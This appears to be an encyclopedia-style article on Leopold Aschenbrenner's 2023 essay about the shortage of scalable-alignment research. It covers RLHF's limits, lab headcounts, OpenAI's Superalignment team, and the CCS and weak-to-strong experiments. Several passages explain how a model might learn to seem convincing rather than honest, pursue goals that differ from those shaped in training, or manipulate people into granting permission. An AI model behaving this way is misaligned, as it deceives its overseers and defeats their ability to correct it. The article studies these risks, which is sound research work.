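# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment"

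## The essay, its author and the problem it describes

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the state of research on controlling very capable AI systems. He published it on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 29 March 2023. It also appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment, in the essay's sense, means getting an AI system to reliably do what its operator tells it to.

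The essay is a little under 4,000 words long, including its 17 footnotes. It reads like an impatient message to friends, with slang and some swearing, and much of the careful argument is in the notes. Aschenbrenner was writing for people who assumed from a distance that AI safety was crowded and well funded, an impression he said he had shared a couple of years earlier. He makes three claims: that very few people were working on how to align AI systems that surpass humans, that most of their research would not solve that problem, and that it was still solvable as a machine learning (ML) problem if someone mounted a far larger and more ambitious effort than any then under way. He calls the problem "scalable alignment" and uses the similar phrase "scalable oversight" for the AI labs' existing plan, which he criticises.

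Aschenbrenner came to the subject from economics. He entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism chapter and graduated as valedictorian at 19, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*. He also did research at Oxford, including an internship at the Global Priorities Institute, where he co-wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell. In early 2022 he joined the small staff of the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried. They expected to give away billions of dollars. Then Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, according to Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit over possible…*. Aschenbrenner was one of five people who signed the resignation letter, *The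 FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.

He next joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2023. In the essay he criticises OpenAI's alignment plan and counts the people on its team, so whether he already worked there affects how to read it. No published account gives his start date, but the available evidence suggests that he joined after the essay. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been "right before my cliff", the point at which an employee's first block of equity vests. According to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, OpenAI's cliff was the industry's usual 12 months until the company halved it in April 2025. If he was just short of 12 months when he was fired, he would have started in April 2023 or a little later.

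A remark by OpenAI is consistent with Aschenbrenner having written the essay before he joined the company. In a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a spokesperson said OpenAI had told its board about an early-2023 security breach before he joined. Executives told the staff about the breach that April. The essay also reads like the work of an outsider, because Aschenbrenner gives only an approximate headcount for OpenAI and prefaces his account of its hiring with "from my understanding". He may have joined only a few weeks after writing it, though, so he could already have been talking to the company at the time.

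Aschenbrenner thanks Collin Burns, an ML researcher, for years of discussion and for help with the writing, but says the opinions are his own. The two later worked together at OpenAI. Patel and Holden Karnofsky commented on a draft. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Aschenbrenner recommends his writing on AI risk above anyone else's.

### How training on human feedback works, and where it should fail

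The technical argument starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that labs were using in 2023 to make chatbots behave. A language model fresh from its first stage of training only continues text. It may continue a question with an answer, or with five more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people a prompt $x$ and two candidate replies, and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts those choices. The usual formula is

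$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even split among raters, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of them prefer the higher-scoring reply. In the last step the developers adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This procedure doesn't directly measure whether a reply is true, legal or safe. Those qualities affect the score only to the extent that raters notice them. Scattered mistakes do little harm, because if one tired rater picks the worse of two recipes, the others outvote her. But outvoting can't correct mistakes that all the raters share. Suppose two replies are identical except that one has a flaw nobody can see. The raters split evenly, so training doesn't favour the sound reply. If the flaw makes the reply look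 slightly better, as when a plan promises more profit because it skips a legal requirement, raters will prefer that reply and training will make flaws of that kind more common. Hiring more raters of the same ability doesn't help, and training harder on their scores probably makes things worse.

Aschenbrenner puts it more briefly: "if you can't reliably detect bad behavior, you can't reliably prevent bad behavior". He credits Burns with the wording. He expected that as models became superhuman, people would lose the ability to detect bad behaviour and so to train it away. In the interview with Patel he gave the same reason for having joined OpenAI, where his team's task was to find a successor to RLHF. He said a superintelligent model might produce something like a million lines of complex code, and its raters would have no idea what was going on in it.

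Aschenbrenner thought RLHF worked fairly well on the models of 2023. In his view, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the AI company Anthropic's Claude behaved quite well. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had some bizarre failures, but he thought its makers had probably not used RLHF on it. If he believed the method would carry over to superhuman systems, he wrote, he would think "we're totally fine". He also considered whether AI raters could replace human ones. Anthropic was already using a technique called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies for harmlessness against written principles. Aschenbrenner expected it to hit the same limit, because Anthropic still relied on human ratings for helpfulness and the AI's judgements depended on earlier training supervised by humans.

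The step from "superhuman" to "beyond human supervision" is contestable, because people can often check work that they could not have produced. A computer can verify a long mathematical proof line by line, and a chess program's strange move proves sound when the program wins. So the argument applies fully only to outputs that neither a rater nor a simple test can judge. How many important outputs are like that is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how far AI assistance can extend what a rater can judge. The labs' plan relied on such assistance. In both of the essay's worked examples, no simple test exists.

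### The two GPT-7 examples

Each example involves an imaginary model called GPT-7, three generations after GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the essay. In the business example, GPT-7 is starting to become superhuman at many tasks and can use the internet and software tools. Its owner asks for help running a company. GPT-7 proposes a very complicated series of actions, along with code, and the owner wants to know whether the plan would break any laws.

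The owner can't tell, because the consequences of the actions are too complicated for a person to work out fully. Training the model beforehand to propose only lawful plans would have required raters who could recognize unlawful ones, and they couldn't have judged plans this complex either. The owner could carry out the plan and see whether it leads to prosecution, but by then the harm has happened. Aschenbrenner deliberately chose a mundane case. A reader who finds talk of human extinction far-fetched can still see that a company would not want to run software like this. The case also shows how the problem differs from most of the alignment work that companies were doing at the time, such as stopping ChatGPT from saying offensive things, where any rater can spot the failure.

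The business example looks manageable on its own. Firms already act on legal advice that their owners can't evaluate, and they rely on second opinions, auditors, insurance and the courts. An owner could also ask for a simpler plan. These safeguards are slow and imperfect, but they work because someone eventually finds most of the errors and the damage is usually limited.

The research example, which he says he particularly cares about, lacks those safeguards. GPT-7 is becoming superhuman at AI research. It proposes a more advanced AI system, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code built on ideas well beyond the state of the art. It also reports that it has engineered a way to align the new system, but no human can evaluate that solution either. The developers have to decide whether to build the system.

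The developers could ask GPT-7 whether its safety solution will work. But if they trained the model on ratings from people who could not check such answers, they trained it to be convincing, which requires honesty only where someone can catch a lie. Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2023 nobody had a way to know whether a model was answering such questions honestly. A wrong decision would also have lasting effects, because the new system would be more capable than GPT-7 and harder to supervise, and might design its own successor. He thought most of the existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome, came from the systems that the first AGIs go on to build rather than from the first AGIs themselves.

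### Paperclips, obedience and evolution

Many readers in 2023 knew AI risk from a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the story, a company that wants more paperclips gives an AI a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, with more paperclips always ranking higher. The AI pursues it literally and turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. People concluded that someone must write a better formula, one that could represent human values.

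Aschenbrenner thought the story was no longer useful. In his view, the task is to get an AI "to reliably do whatever a human operator tells them to do", which does not require encoding human values. Alignment succeeds even if the operator wants to maximise paperclip production, as long as the AI does so in the way the operator intended, which presumably excludes ending the world.

This definition narrows the problem. It requires only that a system follow one operator's intentions, so people, companies and states don't have to agree about values for an AI to be aligned. Aschenbrenner leaves the question of who the operators should be to politics and law. An aligned AI in his sense will therefore serve a bad operator as reliably as a good one. He accepts this in a footnote, where he calls misuse a real problem and says he worries particularly about global authoritarianism. He expects societies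 to handle misuse much as they already handle companies and people whose aims conflict with everyone else's, with "police AIs" to make sure that other AI systems follow the law. The police AIs would themselves have to obey, and not attempt a coup of their own, so they would also have to be aligned. His expectation also assumes that many parties have powerful AI. The footnote doesn't address the much harder case of a single government with the only obedient superhuman system.

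In another footnote, Aschenbrenner makes a second criticism of the paperclip story, that it is too optimistic. Bostrom's company at least chooses what its AI wants, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that real developers can't install a utility function at all. They choose a metric, and training produces some system that does well on it, but nobody knows what is going on inside that system. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them drives that led to reproduction in the conditions of the time, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sugar, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. The drives stayed when conditions changed, and people now use contraception and get fat from overeating. In the same way, a model could pick up goals that produce good behaviour throughout training but quite different behaviour in situations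 that training never covered.

This difficulty is separate from the one in the body of the essay, though Aschenbrenner does not distinguish them. Even raters who never made a mistake would be rating only what the model does. A model whose goal is to follow instructions and a model whose goal is to get high ratings would behave alike as long as every action was rated, so nobody could tell them apart from their behaviour in that period. Better supervision, which the body of the essay treats as the core of the problem, might therefore not be enough. The analogy with evolution shows that selection for a behaviour can produce a goal that nobody chose, but not how likely this is. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect its products, whereas developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations, study its internals and change the training when they dislike the result.

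### How the three claims depend on each other

Aschenbrenner's claim that few people work on alignment is alarming because he also expects human supervision to fail. A field can be small because its problem is small, or because existing methods will deal with it in time. Someone who expects human feedback to keep working, perhaps with AI help for the raters, can accept every figure in the essay without alarm. But if RLHF stops working once models become more capable than their raters, then people who refine it for today's chatbots are not working on how to align those later models, and the number who are is much smaller than the few hundred alignment researchers Aschenbrenner counts.

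His optimism depends on the same two complaints. He argues that researchers' failure to solve alignment after years of work is little evidence that the problem is very hard, because the effort had been too small and too weak. This argument relies on his low opinion of the field, so a reader who thinks that able people had already made a serious attempt should be less hopeful than he is. The complaints also support recruiting more researchers only if the problem is solvable. If no amount of machine learning research could make a superhuman system obey, bringing in thousands of researchers would waste their time, and the sensible response to a small and misdirected field would be to stop building such systems.

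## The claim that too few people were doing the right research

### The headcount

Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, "counting generously". He compared that with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of about 333 to 1, which he rounded to 300 to 1. The figure of 300 has a reasonable basis. It comes from a 2022 tally that added estimates for about twenty organisations and research groups, plus another 80 people working elsewhere, to reach a total of 277, with a plausible range of 99 to 558.

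The 100,000 figure is much shakier. Aschenbrenner started from the 30,000 people who attended ICML, a leading ML conference, in 2021, and thought it plausible that the whole field was more than three times as large. He shows no calculation. The conference was online that year, so attending was cheap, and not everyone who attends a conference does research. In the body of the essay, the 100,000 are everyone who researches ML or AI, but the summary at the top calls them "ML capabilities researchers", people who make AI more powerful. Many ML researchers do other work, such as classifying medical scans or proving theorems about small models. If one in ten works on making general-purpose AI more capable, the ratio falls to about 33 to 1, or 18 to 1 with the high end of the safety estimate.

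His figures for the AI labs give a different picture again:

| Lab | People on alignment | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 7 | about 400 | about 2% |
| DeepMind | 10–20 | over 1,000 | at most 1–2% |
| Anthropic | 20–30 | somewhat over 100 | roughly 20–30% |

Together that makes 37 to 57 people out of about 1,500, or between one employee in 40 and one in 26. The share of researchers must have been higher, since total staff includes lawyers and office managers. The three counts aren't quite comparable, though. For OpenAI he counted a single team, whereas the 2022 tally listed 20 safety researchers there. For Anthropic he included interpretability work, which he later says is not on track. He also thought Google Brain, Google's other AI lab at the time, had almost nobody working on alignment.

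Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the essay, asked how to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A friend of his was doing a PhD on how ML systems behave in situations unlike their training data. The friend barely knew of effective altruism and would not have called himself a safety researcher, but Guthmann thought the work sounded a lot like safety research. Another reader replied that the work might just be the ordinary testing that developers do to improve a model.

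Both could be right, because the same finding can serve both purposes. Safety researchers invented RLHF, and in *IIIc. Superalignment*, the alignment chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called it the biggest breakthrough for AI's commercial success. He also wrote there that his favourite line of research is how models behave on problems beyond those that people supervised. That is close to what Guthmann's friend was studying, so the 2023 headcount probably missed some people whose work Aschenbrenner would have wanted.

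None of these corrections makes the field large. But a ratio can't show that a field is too small, because that depends on how much work the problem needs. OpenAI built GPT-4 with about 400 employees in total, so 300 able researchers concentrating on one problem would have been a serious force. Aschenbrenner admitted that looking at the research, rather than the numbers, had made the neglect vivid to him. He had found very little that tackled the core difficulties with a plan to solve them within five years.

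### His verdict on each line of research

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Aschenbrenner considered him the most respected alignment researcher in most circles. By 2023 Christiano was trying to develop heuristic arguments, which would explain formally, but less strictly than a proof, why a neural network gives the outputs it does. A developer might use such an explanation to notice when a normal-looking output had an abnormal cause. Aschenbrenner called this work "galaxy-brained math proofs". He was much keener on ARC's tests of what models can do, but he classed those as governance, a way to buy time.

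Aschenbrenner doubted the theoretical research because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and "dumb hacks". One of his examples is the skip connection, which adds a layer's input $x$ to its usual output $f(x)$, so that the layer passes on $f(x)+x$. This makes networks with many layers much easier to train. He expected alignment to come from similar tinkering, though he acknowledged in a footnote that it would need more conceptual work than capabilities had.

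The precedent of skip connections doesn't apply easily to alignment. Skip connections caught on because anyone could add them and see the error rate drop, but by Aschenbrenner's own account, people can't reliably tell whether a fix to a superhuman model has worked.

He was more dismissive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and of independent researchers with similar interests, who worked on decision theory and other abstract questions about rational agents. He did not believe that anyone could solve alignment through work "utterly disconnected from actual ML systems".

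Jonas Hallgren agreed with the general spirit of the essay but defended the theorists. He wrote that most of the 300 were not doing blue-sky theory, and that those who were had their own way of learning from the real world. Christiano, he said, tells a story about how things would go and looks for the point where they fail. Hallgren compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource use it up. Nobody needs a simulation to learn that fishermen will overfish, because there are real fisheries to look at. He also warned that putting a problem into mathematics too early can trap researchers in the wrong picture of it. He accepted that work on the foundations of agency had led to few testable predictions, which he blamed on the difficulty of defining agency.

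Unlike overfished waters, however, superhuman AI did not exist. Theory is still useful, because a story about a future system can expose a flaw in a proposal before anyone builds anything. But such a story can't show that a proposal with no obvious flaw will work.

Aschenbrenner's objection to mechanistic interpretability was mostly about time. Researchers in this area try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. He thought Chris Olah, the best known of them, and his team had made interesting findings, but he compared the work to doing particle physics to secure a nuclear reactor that someone will switch on in two hours. He was glad to have the research in case AGI took a long time, though he doubted anyone would understand a GPT-7 well enough this way.

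### The labs' plan

That left what the labs themselves were doing. Aschenbrenner rejected RLHF as a long-term answer because human raters won't be able to judge superhuman outputs, and he thought that everyone working on it knew this. The labs' plan for what came next, which he labelled "RLHF++" or "scalable oversight", was to push methods like RLHF as far as they would go and use AI assistants to extend what human supervisors could check. Once the labs had AGI that was at least minimally aligned, they would put it to work on alignment research. He thought this was the closest thing to a plausible plan, and he liked that it proceeded by experiment. He also found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better, and he had four complaints:

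- The plan was unambitious. It came too close to improvising and hoping for the best, so it ought to be "Plan B or Plan E".
- It might well fail, as he thought most people working on it would agree, and so it shouldn't be the only plan.
- It assumed that events would move slowly enough for weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, step by step. Aschenbrenner thought that once AI could automate AI research, the step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year. AI researchers could fit many years of work into that time, which gave him some hope. But the proposals relied on people working with AI assistants, so alignment might have to wait for the people, while an AI improving capabilities could just keep pushing up a benchmark score.
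- It would probably end in ambiguity. He imagined a lab that had fixed every strange failure so far, only to find a worse one in each new model. The lab would then have to gamble on releasing a superhuman system, or block one that it really ought to release, "e.g. to beat China".

Evan Gaensbauer replied that the same complaints applied to every other approach in the survey. Almost all alignment researchers, he wrote, admit that their own work might fail and shouldn't be the only plan. His reply seems right about the second complaint and mostly right about the fourth. It is less convincing about the third, because only some approaches leave so much of the hard work to the last few months. The first complaint is weak for a different reason, because Aschenbrenner never says what Plan A is. He praised one recent paper on detecting whether a model is honest, and promised to describe his own ideas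 another time.

Gaensbauer also said that conscientious researchers often avoided ML experiments because they were afraid of speeding up capabilities, and so of increasing the danger. Aschenbrenner treated this distance from real models as a fault, but the commercial success of RLHF suggests that the worry was sensible.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his survey was incomplete. Jack Malde was surprised that it left out inverse reinforcement learning, the approach favoured by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do and stays uncertain enough about the answer to accept correction. Greg Colbourn asked in reply what would stop such a system from manipulating people into giving it permission.

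### The dispute over curating the essay

On 10 April 2023 Lizka Vaintrob, who helped run the EA Forum, curated the essay, which meant recommending it to the Forum's readers. She thought the core message was important and the writing unusually accessible for the subject. She also liked that Aschenbrenner made specific claims that people could disagree with, where others hedged. She shared Guthmann's doubt about comparing safety with capabilities work. She said she knew Aschenbrenner but didn't think this had influenced her.

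Three days later, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, called the curation a bad decision. He accused Aschenbrenner of "strawmanning" nearly everyone in the field, appealing to what he had seen up close instead of engaging with existing arguments, and using phrases like "real science" for something vaguely defined. Kulveit thought Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade more than to explain. He doubted that the Forum would have curated the same ideas from an unknown newcomer.

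The charge of strawmanning is fair where it concerns theory. The essay doesn't explain what a heuristic argument is or why Christiano thought he needed one, and it covers all of MIRI's work in two sentences. The charge is much less fair to the passage on the labs' plan, where Aschenbrenner states the case for it before giving detailed reasons for his doubts. Gaensbauer praised him for explaining his disagreements, since other critics had simply called their colleagues insane. One reader who had found the essay powerful on the EA Forum was confused that readers on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, had received it so much worse.

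### A Warp Speed for alignment

Aschenbrenner wanted the best ML researchers in the world to work on alignment, in billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as the moon landing, the GPT-4 team or Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020. A footnote suggests billion-dollar prizes as an alternative. He compared the work under way in 2023 to giving a few grants to random labs doing basic vaccine science. He didn't think money was the main thing the labs lacked. As he understood it, OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers, but few great ones were working on the problem.

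Under Operation Warp Speed, the government could pay for several candidate vaccines and their factories at the same time because large clinical trials would show which ones worked. Alignment had few candidate solutions and no agreed way to test them, so even a billion-dollar prize would need a judge who could recognise a solution.

Denise Melchin objected that the proposal wasn't an action plan. If Aschenbrenner convinced her, most of the Forum and half of the university-educated professionals in his city, she asked, what should they do now? A reader named Sanjay pointed to the honesty-detection work as one concrete step. That helps an ML researcher who is choosing a project, but a donor or an official still wouldn't know who should run a billion-dollar programme or how to staff it.

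### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, a little over three months after the essay, OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the head of its alignment team, Jan Leike. The new team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the announcement. In the announcement, which The Decoder quoted, the company called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem", much as Aschenbrenner had. He soon worked on the team, but there is no evidence that his essay led to its creation.

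The announcement matched the essay's ambition better than its strategy. OpenAI wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to align superintelligence step by step. This was Aschenbrenner's fallback plan, with far more resources behind it. The team also started with existing staff rather than a wave of new recruits. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined. In December 2023 OpenAI added $10 million for outside researchers through Superalignment Fast Grants, one hundredth of the sum in the essay.

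OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised 20%. Quartz added that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run models. One source said the company never settled whether it had promised 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the real share at 1–2% in 2026, on the oldest hardware. Even if the promise was 5% a year, that is less than half of it, unless the two percentages refer to different totals.

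Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year programme, and moved the work into the company's wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April, repeated his old title in Situational Awareness in June, writing "Nobody's on the ball!" He counted "maybe a few dozen serious researchers" on the problem, a stricter standard than the one behind his earlier figure of 300 for the whole field. The people he had counted at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 also came to a few dozen, so by the stricter standard the number had hardly changed. He also mentioned having about 20 colleagues, compared with the seven people he had once counted on OpenAI's team.

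By then he was willing to settle for "muddling through", and he had a higher opinion of some of the research. He now listed scalable oversight among his main bets. He expected it to help when a model's output is too long to check, such as a million lines of code, but less when the ideas are beyond the supervisor, as quantum physics would be for someone who knows only Newtonian physics. He still thought fully reverse-engineering a superhuman model might be impossible, but he had become hopeful about a more modest kind of interpretability, which looks for signs of one thing, such as lying, without explaining the whole network.

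### People and money since then

A 2025 tally similar to the 2022 one found about 600 full-time technical safety researchers and about 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. It may well undercount people at the big labs. The number of technical researchers had roughly doubled in three years, but the companies building AI grew faster. OpenAI went from the 400 or so employees cited in Aschenbrenner's essay to about 3,000. Relative to the size of these companies, the shortage he complained about had probably worsened.

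Funding has grown much faster than headcount. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of those figures are guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Governments have also started funding this work, on a smaller scale. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million and has awarded its first 60 grants. One of its backers, OpenAI, announced a $7.5 million contribution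 in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

The billion dollars arrived about three years after Aschenbrenner asked for it, though it is spread over many organisations and also covers much besides the problem he cared about. The shortage of people he described remains. Training programmes expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 new researchers in 2026, but the field has too few experienced researchers to supervise them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, donors hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but most of it is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. Coefficient Giving's AI teams were recruiting for those jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

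The nearest thing to the concentrated effort Aschenbrenner imagined is Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK institute. Coefficient Giving has awarded it a grant of up to $160 million, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution gets $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

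Aschenbrenner would probably not have chosen the research programme that Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. They call most of the labs' alignment work "reactive" because it produces methods that work, with little insight into whether or when they will fail. This is close to Aschenbrenner's complaint about ambiguity. But they propose more theory, and the areas that excite them include heuristic arguments and the foundations of agency, both of which he had dismissed. They argue that AI can now do much of the research, and that proofs help people tell real progress from apparent progress when AI produces results in bulk. They also concede a good part of his case, writing that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers build the most advanced models.

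In other respects, the field has moved the way he wanted. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) lists dated events in the field's history. The share concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. RLHF has become part of ordinary machine learning. Interpretability was among the three largest areas of technical safety work by 2025, but a full account of a large model still looks distant, and Irving and colleagues aim only for a better understanding of deep learning. The labs still rely mainly on experiment. Scalable oversight remains an active research area, and Irving and colleagues hope to prove that some versions, such as having AIs debate each other, would be safe under stated assumptions about training. They say they know of no approach, including their own, that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

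## The claim that alignment is a solvable machine learning problem

More money and researchers help only if research can solve alignment. On For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner described himself as "really quite optimistic" that it could, mainly because of how he thought machine learning makes progress.

Aschenbrenner expected alignment to advance through experiments, like the rest of deep learning. Five years before the essay, researchers who worried about deceptive AI had little to work with except thought experiments, but by 2023 they had models capable enough to study. He considered the failure of years of earlier work to solve alignment "~zero evidence" against his view, because the same level and quality of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either.

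How much past failure should count against alignment being tractable depends on how good the effort was. Suppose a reader starts out thinking alignment is equally likely to be tractable or intractable. If the effort was so weak that it would have missed the solution to a tractable problem 95% of the time, the failure should lower her estimate that alignment is tractable from 50% to about 49%. If the effort was good enough to succeed half the time, her estimate should fall to 33%. Aschenbrenner's point about past effort therefore holds if he is right about the quality of the field. But it only gives readers a reason to stay near their initial estimate, so someone who began at 10% would stay at about 10%.

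The comparison with GPT-4 also omits that its developers could measure their progress, while alignment researchers had no such measure for superhuman systems. A case for optimism therefore has to come from experiments that provide evidence about models nobody can supervise, and Aschenbrenner thought he had seen one such experiment.

### Finding what a model knows without asking it

Aschenbrenner proposed that researchers work out which methods might keep working without human supervision, then test them on current models. His example was *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author, Collin Burns, helped him write the essay.

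A language model can output something false even if it has the information to do better, for instance because it is imitating people who believe a myth. Burns and colleagues looked for that information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had no labels to say which statements were true. Instead they relied on logic, since a clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

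1. Collect yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", without their answers.
2. Turn each question into two texts, $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No".
3. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
4. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
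5. Train a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn the activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 scores zero, the best possible score.

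Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This result is the closest to lie detection, but it comes from a single model. CCS also only sorts questions into two groups, without indicating which group is "yes". For their evaluation, the researchers tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one, though they also sketched a way to choose without labels.

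The method is appealing because no step in the training depends on a person judging an answer, so it might still work once people can no longer judge. But it assumes that few things inside a model besides truth behave consistently in this way.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that this assumption was wrong. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$ has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero. A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even can therefore score as well as one that detects truth.

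The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They started with film reviews, which CCS could normally sort into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film. In another experiment, they told the model that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

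The Alice results point to the more serious problem. A model that predicts human writing probably represents the beliefs of many kinds of people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few candidates, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expected far too many for this to work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up on the same kind of probe, accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

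This episode partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim. Someone proposed a method, others tested it, and within a year the field knew about a specific flaw, which is how an experimental science should work. However, the critics could see the probes failing only because they already knew which reviews were positive, and nobody would already know which of a superhuman model's claims were true.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

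At OpenAI, Burns and Aschenbrenner wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with ten others (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Since nobody can yet watch humans supervise a superhuman model, the team had a small model supervise a large one, using tasks with known answers so that it could check the results.

They trained the small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

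$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% right and the large model could get 90%. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, which is a PGR of 0.5. If it only copies the small model's answers, including the mistakes, the PGR is 0.

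It isn't obvious that a student should ever beat its teacher in this way. The researchers argue that a large model has already learned a lot from its first stage of training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. They tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
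|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models were close in size | Training through a series of intermediate models |
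| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies without their ratings, which added 10–20 points |

The last row matters most for alignment, because predicting human preferences is the job of the reward model in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, which supports Aschenbrenner's diagnosis. The improvements support his optimism, but no single method worked on all three tasks, and the team couldn't explain why results were so much better on the language benchmarks than on the preference task.

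They also listed ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may find it easy to copy their human supervisors' errors. The large models in the study had not explicitly learned to imitate small models in their first stage of training, and even after training on the small models' labels, the larger ones copied fewer of the mistakes.
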